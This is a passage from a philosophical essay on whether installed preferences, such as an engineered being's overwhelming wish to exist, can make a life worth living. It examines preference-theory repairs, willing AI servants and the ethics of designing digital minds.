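The second premise assumes that a wish can meaningfully be given a strength of 50 or 70. Within one mind it can, because choices between risks reveal how strong the desires are. Suppose the being in pain counts ceasing to exist as 0. A cure would satisfy both of its frustrated desires, so its life would score *s* plus 60 after a cure, compared with *s* minus 60 now. It should therefore accept a treatment that will either cure it or kill it whenever the risk of death is below 120/(*s* + 60). At *s* = 70 it would accept a risk of up to about 92 per cent, and at *s* = 1,140 no more than 10 per cent. At *s* = 50 the limit is above 1, which means that the being would rather die than go on as it is.

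Comparisons between minds are harder. Shulman and Bostrom point out that in the standard theory of rational choice, which derives from John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, multiplying all of an agent's utilities by ten does not change what it chooses. Its choices therefore do not show whether a utility of 10 for it is more or less than a utility of 10 for someone else. Comparing the being in pain with people who have excellent lives requires another way to put their utilities on a common scale.

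Shulman and Bostrom describe proposals that give every agent's preferences equal weight, which would mostly prevent minds with superhumanly strong preferences from counting for more. They object that such proposals might give a digital thermostat the same weight as a psychologically complex mind, and ignore the emotional colouring by which people ordinarily judge how strong a desire is. *Questions about and Objections to 'Sharing the World with Digital Minds' (2020)*, a commentary written for Arb Research, criticizes this discussion for offering little argument that stronger-than-human preferences are possible and mostly explaining why strength is hard to compare.

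The complaint seems fair, but it weakens the argument about engineered beings less than one might expect. A simple equal-say rule would rescale each being's desires so that their strengths add up to 100. At *s* = 70 the being's desires add up to 130 before rescaling, so its score shrinks from 10 to about 7.7. A million such beings then total 7.7 million, less than the 9 million of the excellent lives, if each of those still scores plus 90 after rescaling. The maker can restore the ranking by raising *s* to 72, which brings the total to about 9.1 million. Rescaling stops any score from reaching 100, but at *s* = 1,140 the being in pain scores 90, as much as somebody with an excellent life.

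Rescaling also cannot change which side of zero a life is on. Whenever *s* is above 60, the being would rather go on than cease to exist, and a self-assessment criterion requires only that preference. The premise can therefore be that a maker could give a being a wish to exist that outweighed its other desires, which is weaker than "any strength". Some miserable people fight fiercely to stay alive, which suggests that evolution has sometimes produced such a wish already.

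### The willing dish and the sour grapes

A being could also be designed to want to die. In Douglas Adams's comic novel *The Restaurant at the End of the Universe*, a large bovine animal engineered to want to be eaten comes to the diners' table and recommends parts of its body. Once one of them has ordered steaks, it goes off to shoot itself, promising to be humane about it. Arthur, a visitor from Earth, is horrified. His companion Zaphod thinks it better to eat an animal that wants to be eaten than one that does not.

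Zaphod has a point if the diners are going to eat some animal anyway, because a willing one is spared the terror. But if the wish to go on living were the test, this animal's life would not be worth continuing, even though nothing in the scene suggests that it is suffering or that its next year would be bad. An installed wish can therefore make a good life fail the test, just as it can make a bad life pass.

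Preferences can also diverge from welfare when nobody has designed them. In *Sour Grapes* (1983), the political theorist Jon Elster called preferences adaptive when people come, without meaning to, to want only what they can get, like the fox in the fable who decides that the grapes he cannot reach are sour. The economist Amartya Sen thought that this made reports of satisfaction a poor guide to deprivation. He cited a health survey taken near Calcutta in 1944, the year after the height of the Bengal famine, in which nearly half of the widowers but hardly any of the widows described themselves as ill or in indifferent health. Sen thought that the widows had learned to expect little, not that they were healthier. The philosopher Martha Nussbaum similarly observed that severely malnourished women in rural Andhra Pradesh had not thought of their condition as unhealthy until a government programme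 encouraged them to compare it with other possibilities.

In these cases, as in the case of the being in pain, the subject judges a bad life favourably. But the widows seem to have stopped complaining, whereas the being in pain wants relief as much as ever. Its maker has outweighed the complaint with something else.

An engineered wish to exist is also harder to change than an adaptive preference. Someone who suspects that a preference is adaptive can offer the person an education, an income or a look at how other people live, and ask again. They can also appeal to an earlier preference, since the fox wanted the grapes before he found that he could not reach them. The engineered being never had an earlier preference, and it may know all about painless lives and want one, yet still prefer its present life to none. Information and opportunity will not change its answer, which does not rest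 on ignorance or resignation.

### Evolution installed our wish too

Natural selection gave human beings a wish to live that they did not choose. It favoured creatures that struggled to survive because they left more offspring, whether or not they enjoyed their lives. If that wish can count in favour of a human life, it seems arbitrary to dismiss the same wish in an engineered being because it came from a laboratory.

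In *Designing People to Serve* (2011), the philosopher Steve Petersen observes that although breeders deliberately gave Labrador retrievers a love of fetching, the dogs themselves want to fetch, and fetching is part of what is good for them. He then imagines that humans evolve over hundreds of millions of years to have much stronger desires to do art or science, and that a machine builds a molecule-for-molecule duplicate of one of these future people. The two have the same desires and will live in the same way. Petersen thinks it very odd to hold that the evolved person acts freely and the duplicate does not. He adds that if God turned out to have designed humanity, nobody should conclude that humans had no purposes of their own.

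The duplicate is a good argument that origin does not in itself affect how well a life goes. If two lives contain the same experiences and the same satisfied desires, hedonism and the simple preference theory must give them the same score. But this does not help the self-assessment criterion. If a chance mutation, rather than a maker, produced a creature in constant pain with an overwhelming wish to exist, its score would still be plus 10 and its days would still be wretched. The objection does not depend on the maker, who only makes the example easy to imagine and perhaps likely to happen.

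The origin of a wish to exist affects what an observer can infer from it. Suppose a designer makes two beings. The first being's wish to exist always has the same strength, while the second's grows when its days go well and fades when they go badly. Both wishes are artificial, but only the second being's wish is evidence that its life is going well. Human wishes to live fall between these two cases, because fear and the drive to survive sustain many of them, but not all, through misery.

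Shulman and Bostrom give another reason for caution about the human case. An animal can lose all its future chances of reproduction by staying in a fire for a few moments, while no single meal or mating gains it nearly as much. Selection may therefore have made the worst pains more intense than the best pleasures. If they are right, we could expect evolution to produce creatures that suffer a great deal and still cling to life. The comparison with natural selection therefore gives us some reason to trust our own wish to live a little less, and it does not vindicate the engineered wish. Humans still have other evidence about their lives, such as how much of the day they spend in pain.

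### Whether overruling the being is disrespectful

The being in pain might also protest when an observer tells it that its life is not worth living, since it has considered its life and wants to live. The observer's attitude sounds much like that of outsiders who judge a person's whole life by the wheelchair they see.

What respect requires depends on whether the being already exists. If it does, its wish to go on is a strong reason not to kill it. Killing it against its will would be a serious wrong even if the rest of its life held far more bad than good, just as a patient may be entitled to continue a treatment her doctors think isn't helping her. Its maker should also try to stop the pain, which the being wants too. An admirer who cited only its wish to exist would be ignoring its other desires. Schwitzgebel and Garza (2015), in *A Defense of the Rights of Artificial Intelligences*, argue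 that makers would probably owe the beings they create more than they ordinarily owe strangers.

A maker who decides against creating a being because its life would be bad does not overrule its verdict or frustrate its wish to exist, because nobody exists to have either. His judgment insults nobody for the same reason. If the prospect of the being's later approval were enough to make creating it respectful, he could make any creation respectful by designing the being to approve. Pallies asks a different question, whether expected approval can *excuse* creating somebody, and he thought that it could not when the harm was too great.

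So one can consistently hold that nobody should have made this being and that nobody may now destroy it. The second judgment does not require believing that the being's life is worth living in the welfare sense.

### Minds that would approve of their creation

Most of the philosophical writing on engineered beings concerns digital minds, meaning minds that run on computers and are conscious or otherwise morally significant. Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom argue that such minds could get far more welfare than human beings from the same resources. Among other reasons, digital minds could have very intense pleasures, faster subjective time, preferences that take few resources to satisfy, and preferences of superhuman strength. In the example, the wish to exist is both superhumanly strong and easy to satisfy.

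Shulman and Bostrom also consider whether a preference theory could block these cases by counting only preferences that meet some further condition. For instance, the mind might have to endorse the preference on reflection, or smile and feel joy when it is satisfied. They think a designer could probably meet these conditions too. The next section discusses whether a preference theory could include a condition that a designer could not meet.

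The same two philosophers separate approval from welfare in *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society* (2023), a list of tentative claims. One is that if an AI can evaluate its own creation, its makers should design and treat it so that it is likely to approve of it. They add that people have reason not to make a mind whose life will probably be wretched, whether or not it would be glad to exist. They particularly worry about what they call "engineered consent to misery". On this view, the maker of the being in pain should not have made it, even though it approves of its own existence.

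Bostrom and Shulman also deny that informed consent reliably protects AIs, even those as capable as a human adult. They worry that makers will engineer the consent, and that a single unusually compliant mind could copy itself many times to meet the demand for compliant workers, forming an enormous exploited underclass. Consent protects human beings partly because the person who asks for it has not chosen what the other person wants. When a maker has chosen both how an AI is treated and its attitude to that treatment, asking for its consent adds no independent check.

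Shulman and Bostrom do not conclude that it is wrong to choose a mind's preferences. In the earlier paper, they compare it with genetically engineering children to hold particular values, which many people find objectionable, but they see two differences. Parents can leave a child's default values alone, whereas a programmer has to give a digital mind some preferences. An engineered child might also have deeper inclinations that conflicted with the installed ones and left her feeling guilty or thwarted, whereas a designer might be able to make a digital mind more unified. Designing a more unified mind is kinder, but it makes the mind's testimony less useful, because inner conflict is one way an outsider might discover that something was wrong.

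### Willing servants

The best-developed dispute is about beings much better off than the one in constant pain. *The ethics of robot servitude* (Petersen 2007) defends building robots that are persons, with intelligence comparable to ours, and that are designed to want to do work humans dislike. A laundry robot might find clean clothes as rewarding as humans find food or sex. Petersen sets aside cases of altering an existing person's desires, which he thinks is plainly wrong. His robots have had their desires from the start, and nobody forces them to work.

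Petersen argues that even if a life of laundry is less fulfilling than a life of sculpture, the maker has not deprived the laundry robot of anything, because that robot could never have been a sculptor. Had the maker pressed a different button, a different person would have existed. This is an instance of the non-identity problem, the difficulty of explaining how an act can be wrong if it leaves nobody worse off than they would otherwise have been. Petersen grants that one may have reason to make the sculptor *rather than* the laundry robot. But he sees no good reason against making both, unless it is always wrong to add a worthwhile life when a better one is possible. If that were always wrong, he thinks, people should prevent animals from breeding and leave parenthood to those whose children would have the best lives.

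His defence depends on the robots' lives being good. He says it would be wrong to design a person to lead a predictably miserable life, or to crave work that is dangerous for them, and he thinks making Adams's animal would probably be wrong too. Even in the leading defence of engineered desires, then, a being's desire for the life its maker has given it is not enough to justify making it.

The philosophers Eric Schwitzgebel and Mara Garza are Petersen's main opponents. In *Designing AI with Rights, Consciousness, Self-Respect, and Freedom*, they are especially worried that people will create AI of human moral standing designed to want to sacrifice itself cheerfully for its creators. They propose that designers should give such AI self-respect and the freedom to explore other values. Schwitzgebel (2025), in *Against Designing “Safe” and “Aligned” AI Persons (Even If They’re Happy)*, develops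 the argument through Klara, the devoted artificial companion in Kazuo Ishiguro's novel *Klara and the Sun*. Klara is happy, and would give her life for even a modest improvement in the life of the girl she serves. Schwitzgebel thinks making her would be an atrocity, because she is intelligent enough to see herself as an equal but lacks the emotional capacity to value herself as one.

Schwitzgebel supports this by arguing from consistency. Most people agree that it is bad to fail to recognise the moral worth of others, and it would be odd if one's own worth were the only exception. He does not object to humble work itself, and describes a man who has cleaned a university cafeteria since the 1980s, enjoys talking with the professors and rides his motorcycle in the desert at weekends. The man has arranged his life to suit himself and would leave if the job became unpleasant, whereas Klara would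 stay. Schwitzgebel admits that classical utilitarians, who count only pleasure and suffering, will probably be unmoved.

In *Against Willing Servitude*, Adam Bales (2024) agrees that people should not make willing servants, but bases his argument on autonomy. He considers AIs that are happy, free to leave and morally well behaved, and that desire only to serve. Such an AI vacuums because a human wants the room vacuumed, so all its aims derive from someone else's. Bales compares it with the philosopher Thomas Hill's example of a wife who is utterly devoted to serving her husband, and buys the clothes and invites the guests that he prefers. The AI is even more servile, since the wife presumably has some desires of her own.

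Bales does not object to every desire that another agent has chosen. He doubts that his own autonomy would suffer if a god had designed him. He thinks the designer must respect the being's agency, and that making all of someone's desires serve one's own convenience fails to do so. He also relies on a case from the philosopher Alfred Mele, in which a dean hypnotises Beth, a relaxed student, until she is psychologically just like her hard-working colleague Ann. The two now want the same things, but it is natural to say that only Ann is autonomous.

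This is the best reply to Petersen's duplicate, since it describes two similar minds whose different histories seem to matter. But the dean overrode desires Beth used to have, and Petersen has already set such cases aside. For a being that has wanted to serve from its first moment, the reply depends mostly on the claim about disrespect, so someone who sees nothing disrespectful in making a contented laundry robot has less reason to change her mind.

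Little of this dispute is about whether the servants' lives are worth living. Schwitzgebel allows that Klara's life seems worthwhile but claims that this does not settle whether anyone may make her. He imagines parents who have a child only on the understanding that they will give it a happy life until it is nine and then kill it painlessly, to save money for other things. The child might rather exist than not, but the parents still act wrongly. Bales cites Gregory Kavka's similar case of a couple who conceive a child in order to sell it into slavery. Bales grants for the sake of argument that existence as a willing servant may be no worse for the AI than never existing, but he denies that an act has to leave somebody worse off to be wrong. For example, a husband who changes his wife's restaurant order while she is out of the room may wrong her even if the meal does her no harm.

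The two cases about children are not quite parallel to the laundry robot's, because the killing and the sale wrong a child who already exists. But they show that positive welfare and the subject's own approval can leave open whether an act is permissible. Someone who objects to making Klara therefore need not claim that her welfare is below zero. If autonomy is a component of welfare, as on Hooker's list, her life will be somewhat worse than it feels to her, but showing that this outweighs all her happiness would take a further argument. The being in constant pain is different, because the reason against making it is simply how bad its life would be for it.

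### Statements by trained AI systems

Existing AI systems can say that they want or don't want to exist, but these statements may not be self-assessments. Schwitzgebel doubts that philosophers will settle within twenty years what gives a being human moral standing, or how to tell a conscious AI from one that merely mimics consciousness. Even if a system were conscious, its statements would raise the problem of the installed wish. A language model learns from human writing, which is full of the fear of death, and its developers then train it further towards the answers they prefer. It might state a wish to continue because people write such things, or deny having one because its developers rewarded the denial. Neither statement would be much evidence about its welfare if the system would have said the same thing however well or badly things were going for it. Statements that varied with the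 system's treatment, in ways its training had not taught it to imitate, would be better evidence, for the same reason that a wish that fades on bad days is more informative than one fixed at 70.

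## Can preference theories of welfare be repaired?

On the simple preference theory, the being in constant pain scores *s* minus 60, so its maker can give it a life worth living by setting *s* at 70. A preference theorist who rejects this result has to change which wants the theory counts, or how it adds them up. The revised theory must still count good lives as worth living, and those contain frustrated wants too. An ordinary person might have satisfied wants totalling 500 in strength and frustrated wants totalling 60, for a score of 440 on the simple theory. A successful repair would keep this person's score above zero and put the score of the being in pain below zero, whatever the value of *s*.

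Changing the formula for welfare is not enough on its own to repair the theory. Hemmerich (2023), in *Trivially Satisfied Desires*, gives four formulas for turning desires into a level of welfare. Let *D* be the strength of a desire, and let *S* be 1 if it is satisfied and 0 if it is not. The simple theory sums *D* × (2*S* − 1), so frustrations count as negative. Another formula sums *D* × *S* and ignores frustrations, which makes the problem worse because the being in pain then scores *s*. A third divides the strength of the satisfied desires by the strength of all desires. At *s* = 70 the being then scores 0.54 and the ordinary person 0.89, but the maker can make them equal by setting *s* at 500. The fourth formula counts only frustrations, and one of the repairs below is based on it.

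### Preferences about a whole life

Parfit (1984), in *What Makes Someone's Life Go Best*, calls theories that add up all of a person's desires summative, and argues against them with a case much like that of the being in pain. Somebody injects you with an addictive drug. Each morning you wake with an extremely strong desire for another injection, which you can satisfy at once from an ample supply. Neither the desire nor the injection is pleasant or painful. Your preference not to be an addict is mild, since the main inconvenience is having to carry the drug around. If that preference has a strength of 30 and each morning's desire has a strength of 50, a summative theory implies that the injections have made your life better by the first morning and improve it further every day, which Parfit finds implausible.

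One might reply that a desire should not count if the person would prefer not to have it. Parfit objects that someone in great pain intensely desires not to be in it and would prefer not to have that desire, so the rule absurdly implies that great pain cannot be bad for anyone. The rule would also help the maker, because it would remove the being's desire for the pain to stop (strength 40) but keep the wish to exist, if the being is happy to have that wish. The being's score would then rise to *s* minus 20.

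Parfit prefers to count only global preferences, which are about a whole life, or about some part of a life considered as a whole. You would globally prefer not to be an addict, even after taking the morning cravings into account, so the cravings do not count again. Parfit also thinks global preferences give the right answer about very long lives. On a summative theory, fifty superb years worth 100 each are worse than a drab life worth 1 a year that lasts more than 5,000 years. Parfit would prefer the fifty years and thinks they would be the better life.

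The being in pain would globally prefer a painless life, so a global theory correctly implies that a cure would benefit it. But a ranking of possible lives does not show where zero lies. A natural way to find zero is to ask whether the being prefers its life to no life at all, and its maker has already fixed that preference. The ordinary person's life is likewise above zero if she prefers it to none. The global theory therefore depends more on the preference for existence than the simple theory does, because the simple theory counts that preference as only one desire among many.

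A maker could install a global preference in Parfit's addict too, with a second drug that makes the addict glad to be addicted. Parfit's treatment of conflicting preferences does not rule this out. He imagines choosing between a party and an evening at home with *King Lear*, where he would be glad of either choice. If he would be mildly glad of the party but very glad of the play, he says, the play gives him the better evening. By the same reasoning, the addicted life is better if the second drug makes the addict gladder of it than he would have been of staying free of addiction.

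### Satisfaction as a cancelled debt

The fourth of Hemmerich's formulas comes from the philosopher Christoph Fehige. In *A Pareto Principle for Possible People* (1998), he argues that, other things equal, having no preference is just as good as having a satisfied one, a view he calls antifrustrationism. Dietz (2023), in *Making desires satisfied, making satisfied desires*, quotes Fehige's example of painting the tree nearest to Sydney Opera House red and giving Kate a pill that makes her wish it were red. Fehige asks whether this has really done her a favour. Peter Singer has described a similar view as a moral ledger in which creating an unsatisfied preference enters a debit, satisfying it cancels the debit, and nothing ever produces a credit.

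This prevents the maker from improving the being's score. Its wish to exist creates a debit of *s*, its existence cancels the debit, and it scores minus 60 whatever *s* is. But the ordinary person also scores minus 60, because satisfying wants worth 500 only brings her back to where she would have been without them. A person who got everything she wanted would score zero, which is no better than never having been born, and a single unsatisfied want would make her score negative. Fehige accepts this pessimism, and Dietz notes that Benatar does too.

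Singer proposed adding a fixed amount, *L*, to everyone's score, so that a life can contain some frustration and still be above zero. If *L* is 100, the being and the ordinary person both score 40, and if *L* is 50, they both score minus 10. No value of *L* puts them on opposite sides of zero. Hemmerich reports that Singer concedes the adjustment seems ad hoc.

Antifrustrationism also implies that losing an unsatisfied desire is as good as satisfying it. In one of Hemmerich's cases, a prisoner called Beth wants to be free. She can try to escape through a tunnel, which will probably work, or take a pill that is certain to remove her desire for freedom. If her life outside would contain as many other frustrations, the pill is the better choice for her on this view, because it carries no risk. Zinke argues in *Two Ways to Satisfy (and No Way to Satisfy Utilitarians)* that it is sometimes right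 to change people's preferences to fit the facts, but Beth's case doesn't seem to be one of those cases.

### Reasons that depend on a want existing

Frick (2014), in *Making People Happy, Not Making Happy People*, defends the common intuition that there is a strong moral reason not to create a person whose life would not be worth living, but no moral reason to create a person just because her life would be worth living. On his account, our reasons to give people well-being are conditional on their existence. He sees a deep parallel between having children and promising, since someone who has made a promise has a reason to keep it, but the fact that she could keep a promise is no reason to make one.

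Single desires can be treated in the same way. Brian Barry suggested that a preference theorist might be "in favor of making desires satisfied, but neutral about making satisfied desires". Dietz calls this the reactive view. On the proactive view, people benefit from acquiring new satisfied desires. The reactive view explains why the drug does not seem to benefit the addict. It also fits Connie Rosati's thought that what is good for a person must suit her. Rosati says that if hypnosis or brain surgery gives a person a new concern, it has made her fit the thing she now cares about. The proactive view better explains why it is good to introduce a friend to a dish she will come to love, and why death is bad for a carefree teenager who has no significant desires about the distant future.

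On Frick's view, the being's wish gives its maker no reason to create it, however strong the wish would be, and the same is true of the ordinary person's 440. This rules out the argument that makers ought to fill the world with such beings because their lives would be so good. But there is a reason *against* creating the being only if its life would not be worth living, and Frick deliberately takes no stand on what makes a life worth living. If we use the simple theory to decide that, there is a strong reason not to create the being at *s* = 50 but none at *s* = 70, so the maker can still excuse himself by strengthening the wish.

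A preference theorist could make each satisfaction conditional but count the frustrations in full. There would then be 60 units of reason against creating the being and no welfare-based reason in favour. The same would be true of the ordinary person, so this version has the same pessimistic result as antifrustrationism about creating people.

The reactive view is difficult to state without some such drawback. Dietz imagines a woman who has been hypnotised into wanting a copy of *The Song of Roland*. The hypnosis may not have benefited her, but now that she wants the book, it seems that getting it would. Dietz therefore considers making welfare relative to the person assessing it. On this proposal, a satisfied desire does not count as a benefit from the point of view of someone who is now deciding whether that desire will exist, but it can from everyone else's.

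Under this proposal, the being at *s* = 70 scores minus 60 from its maker's point of view, if frustrations still count, and plus 10 from the point of view of a bystander who cannot stop him. The ordinary person would score minus 60 from her parents' point of view when they decided to have her, and plus 440 from their neighbours'. Dietz regards this relativity as a serious drawback, because how well a life goes should depend on the facts of that life and not on whose point of view we take.

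### Valuing satisfaction or valuing its object

When a person wants to dance and does, a preference theorist can locate the value in the satisfaction of the preference or in its object, the dancing. In *Value Based on Preferences* (Rabinowicz and Österberg 1996), Jan Österberg defends the satisfaction version and Wlodek Rabinowicz defends the object version. They connect the satisfaction version with a detached spectator who wants everybody's desires to be fulfilled, and the object version with a participant who takes on other people's preferences as if they were her own.

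Van Weelden (2018), in *On Two Interpretations of the Desire-Satisfaction Theory of Prudential Value*, argues that the object version better captures the idea that welfare depends on the subject's own perspective. Someone who wants to dance is usually attracted by dancing, not by the combination of wanting to dance and dancing. On the object version, his desire explains why dancing is good for him but is not part of what is good.

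The distinction helps to explain the dispute about engineered wishes. On the satisfaction version, a maker produces something valuable by creating a wish and satisfying it, and he can do this as often as he likes. On the object version, existence is good for the being because the being wants it, so it is less natural to treat installing the wish as an achievement. But Van Weelden points out that the two versions need not differ on how well off anybody is. The being can still score *s* minus 60 on both, and the ordinary person plus 440.

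Some object theorists go further and use only the preferences that people actually have, even to evaluate situations in which nobody would have them. Van Roojen (1996), reviewing the debate, finds this reading in the defence of the object version. On this reading, a being's wish carries no weight if nobody makes the being, but once someone does, the wish is actual and counts in favour of making the being, so the maker can help to justify his choice by going ahead with it. Van Roojen objects that such a theory can recommend giving people in other circumstances what we actually want, even though they would want something else. Dietz adds Eden Lin's point that the theory can count a person as well off in a world where all the desires she has there are frustrated.

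None of these versions shows that the being is better off existing than not existing. Krister Bykvist, in *The Benefits of Coming into Existence* (2007), argues that creating a person can create things that are good or bad for her, but cannot make her better or worse off than she would otherwise have been. His reason, which Velleman also accepts, is that nothing has value for someone who does not exist. Her preference for existing does not change this, because if she had never existed, she would not have had the preference and nobody would have missed out. Ingmar Persson holds that never existing can be worse for a merely possible person than a good life, but Bykvist and Campbell, in *Persson's merely possible persons* (2020), argue that his argument has false premises and is invalid. If Bykvist is right, a positive score means only that the life contains more satisfaction than frustration.

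### Leaving out the wish to exist

The most direct repair is to stop counting the wish to exist and keep everything else. This gives the verdict we wanted in both cases. The being in pain scores minus 60 whatever *s* is. If the ordinary person's wish to live accounts for 100 of her 500, her score falls from 440 to 340, which is still well above zero.

Excluding the wish to exist is also principled, because the wish adds the same amount to every life the being could have. A cure would raise the being's score by 120 whether or not the wish counts, so counting it only moves the zero point and doesn't affect which life is better for the being.

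But the maker can install another want instead. Suppose he makes the being want 7 to be a prime number, with strength *s*. Since 7 is prime, this want is satisfied and the being is back at *s* minus 60. Hemmerich calls a desire trivially satisfied if it is already satisfied when the person forms it, and argues that real people have such desires. When he was at school, a friend told him about Euler's identity, an equation connecting several of the most important numbers in mathematics. He wanted it to be true because it was beautiful, and only later learned that mathematicians could prove it. He finds it implausible that forming this desire immediately improved his life, apart from any pleasure it later gave him.

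Counting only desires about the subject's own life would exclude the desire about the number 7, but not the desires of Hemmerich's imagined Gertrude, who turns 80 and forms the desire to live past 70, then past 65, and so on. Her desires are even about her life as a whole, so Parfit's global theory does not exclude them either. A maker could likewise give the being a strong desire to live for more than a minute, then satisfy it by leaving the being switched on for two.

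Excluding every desire that is already satisfied when it is formed goes too far. A woman may want her friends to like her when they already do, and a preference theorist should count their affection as good for her. The exclusion can also depend on arbitrary differences in timing. Hemmerich's Dorothy forms a strong desire to live past 50, and the desire counts if she forms it a second before her 50th birthday but not if she forms it on the day. If the exclusion also covered desires that are almost certain to be satisfied later, eating a favourite lunch that one was bound to get would no longer count as a benefit.

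Heathwood has suggested a different restriction, on which a desire counts only if its object genuinely appeals to the person, and a disposition to bring it about is not enough. This would exclude a raw drive to stay alive, like that of MacLean's injured bird, and would put a being with only such a drive at minus 60. But a maker who could choose the strength of the wish could presumably also make existence appeal to the being. Hemmerich also argues that his desire about Euler's identity passes this test, since the equation did appeal to him.

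A better rule might be to exclude any desire that would be satisfied however the subject's life went. This extends the reason for leaving out the wish to exist, and it removes the desire about the number 7 while keeping the desire for friends' affection. The maker then has to give the being a desire that could go unsatisfied but won't. He might build the being with a grey casing, make it want above all to stay grey, and never repaint it. The score is *s* minus 60 again. To exclude this desire, the theorist has to say that staying grey isn't important enough to make up for constant pain. That is plausible, but it is a judgment about what is worth wanting, and the being does not share it.

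### A wish never to die

The examples have assumed that the being's wish to exist is satisfied, but that depends on what it wants. If it wants each day to be alive that day, its wish is satisfied every day of its life. If it wants never to die, and it will die eventually, its wish will be frustrated. At *s* = 70, the lifetime score is plus 10 with the first wish and minus 130 with the second, although the being spends its days in the same way.

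One could treat the wish as partly satisfied, since *S* can be a fraction in Hemmerich's formulas. If the being wants to live for 100 years and lives for 80, *S* might be 0.8, and a wish of strength 70 adds 70 × 0.6, or 42. The being's total is then minus 18. This does not help with a wish to live forever, because any finite number of years is an infinitely small fraction of what the being wants.

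A preference theorist could instead say that a wish never to die is satisfied for as long as the being lives, and that its frustration at death does not count because nobody is left to be frustrated. Parfit rejects this kind of answer. He imagines a man who wants to have been a successful parent, but whose mistakes ruin his children's lives. On a theory that counts desires about one's own life whether or not one learns the outcome, this is bad for him even if he is in exile and never hears of it. Parfit argues that if his ignorance makes no difference, neither does his death, which only ensures that he will never find out. By the same reasoning, the frustration of a wish never to die counts even though the being is dead.

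This has an odd result for human beings. If the ordinary person's wish to live, with a strength of 100, is a wish never to die, her score falls from 440 to 240. Wanting to live forever makes her life as a whole less worth living, unless the wish also changes how she lives. On antifrustrationism, the wish can only lower her score, which falls from minus 60 to minus 160. The Center for Reducing Suffering, which is sympathetic to views of this kind, counts it in their favor that they can explain how premature death harms people, by frustrating their preferences. Less attractively, these views also imply that any mortal who wants to live forever would be better off without the wish. The maker can avoid this problem by installing the daily version of the wish.

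### What an informed subject would want

People often want things because they are mistaken about them, so many preference theorists count only the preferences a person would have if she were fully informed and had thought carefully. This handles ordinary errors well. The ordinary person may want a job she would not want if she knew what it was like, and correcting a few such mistakes would probably leave her not far from 440.

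The wish to exist may survive the correction, since it does not rest on ignorance. Dietz, discussing new desires in general, says that a fully informed person may see no point in acquiring a desire she lacks, but once she has it, there is no reason to suppose that full information would remove it. The being has no self to consult before its creation. If its wish survives the correction, the being still scores *s* minus 60.

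Parfit gives human examples of the same problem. John Rawls imagined a man who wants to spend his life counting blades of grass, and Parfit supposes that the man knows he could do important work in applied mathematics instead. In a worse case, a person who knows all the alternatives most wants to cause as much pain as he can without anyone finding out. Henry Sidgwick, the nineteenth-century utilitarian, added the requirement that a person's desires be in harmony with reason. A preference theorist who accepts this requirement can exclude the being's wish on the ground that it is irrational to prefer such a life to none. But the requirement implies that we have reason to want or not to want some things, whatever we actually prefer, and these may be what an objective list theorist has in mind.

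Parfit thinks a preference theorist cannot adequately defend the theory by saying that such people do not exist and that nobody is going to build the being in pain. If we agree that what the imagined person prefers would be bad for him, we have already given up the claim that his informed preferences determine what is good for him, even if people's informed preferences always match what is good for them in practice.

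### Where the preference came from

As Shulman and Bostrom thought, a designer can probably make a being that meets any condition on what it is like now. But if the condition is that no designer chose the being's preference, a designer who chose it cannot meet that condition.

In *Welfare, Happiness, and Ethics* (1996), L. W. Sumner proposed that welfare consists in being satisfied with one's life, provided that the satisfaction is informed and autonomous. His view concerns satisfaction with a life, not the fulfilment of individual desires, but a preference theorist can borrow the condition. It is meant to discount the contentment of people who have been indoctrinated or manipulated, or who have learned to expect very little, like Sen's widows.

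A person can acquire a preference autonomously by judging it by what she already cares about. Her first preferences come from her genes and upbringing, and they cannot pass that test because she has nothing earlier to judge them by. If preferences count only when they pass, and later preferences inherit the defects of the first ones, then nobody has any preferences that count, and the ordinary person and the being in pain both have zero welfare.

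The theorist could let the first preferences count unless somebody deliberately chose them. The ordinary person then still scores 440, provided her parents did not deliberately choose her desires. But if the being's maker chose all its preferences, its desire for the pain to stop does not count either, and it again scores zero. The theorist may reply that nobody has to install that desire separately, because wanting a pain to stop is part of being in pain. If that is right, the desire counts, the being scores minus 40, and the repair gives the right verdict on both lives.

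Ignoring preferences that someone chose for the subject gives the wrong verdict on the same creature produced by a chance mutation. It still scores plus 10 at *s* = 70, because nobody chose its preferences. This repair also excludes too much. Only the desires of Petersen's evolved person would count, and not those of her duplicate. A robot that loves clean laundry would get nothing good from having its strongest wish fulfilled. That is hard to believe, for the same reason that it is hard to deny that *The Song of Roland* benefits the hypnotised woman.

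A preference theorist's best option is probably to leave out the wish to exist, along with other wants too trivial to make up for serious suffering, and to admit that deciding which wants are trivial is partly a value judgment. The table shows what each of the main repairs implies.

| Repair | Being in pain | Ordinary person | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (simple theory) | *s* − 60 | +440 | A maker can lift any life above zero |
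| Only global preferences | Above zero if it prefers its life to none | Above zero if she prefers her life to none | The maker can install the preference that sets zero |
| Antifrustrationism, or the debit view | −60 | −60 | No life is above zero |
| Debit view with a baseline | *L* − 60 | *L* − 60 | The baseline is ad hoc and does not separate the two lives |
| Conditional reasons | No reason to create it; a reason not to only if its life is not worth living | No reason to create her just because her life would be worth living | The line has to come from another theory |
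| Welfare relative to the assessor | −60 for its maker, *s* − 60 for bystanders | −60 for her parents beforehand, +440 for bystanders | One life has several levels of welfare |
| Object version | *s* − 60 | +440 | It relocates the value without changing the score |
| Leaving out the wish to exist | −60, but *s* − 60 with a substitute want | +340 if the wish has strength 100 | A wider exclusion needs a judgment about which wants matter |
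| Informed preferences | *s* − 60 if the wish survives reflection | About +440 | Requiring rational desires brings in objective values |
| No preferences that a designer chose | 0, or −40 if the desire for relief counts | +440 | Identical lives can get different scores |

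## Can the line be defined by comparing a life with nothing, an empty life or a shorter life?

The scores for the being in pain and the ordinary person rested on the assumption that a life is neutral when its satisfied and frustrated desires cancel out. Anyone who doubts preference theory needs another way to set the zero point, and even a preference theorist should be able to explain why it belongs where desires cancel out. Ideally, everyone could use the same definition of a neutral life, whatever their theory of welfare.

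Parfit wrote that a good life is better than nothing and a bad life is worse than nothing. Brown (2023), in *Better than nothing*, asks what "nothing" refers to. In ordinary talk, it refers to a baseline. If the ketchup has run out and you say that vinegar on your chips is better than nothing, you mean that chips with vinegar are better than the baseline of plain chips. Similarly, when a dying man who has made his farewells decides that lingering would be worse than nothing, he is comparing his life with the extra weeks to his life without them. A whole life has no such baseline, because taking all of it away leaves no life to compare it with.

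Without a baseline, welfare is like temperature in degrees Celsius. We can say that one life is better than another, and by how much, but the zero point is arbitrary. The Total View needs a zero that isn't arbitrary, so a usable definition must make all neutral lives equally good and never rank a good life below one that is not good. Several definitions fail these seemingly trivial requirements.

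### Never having existed

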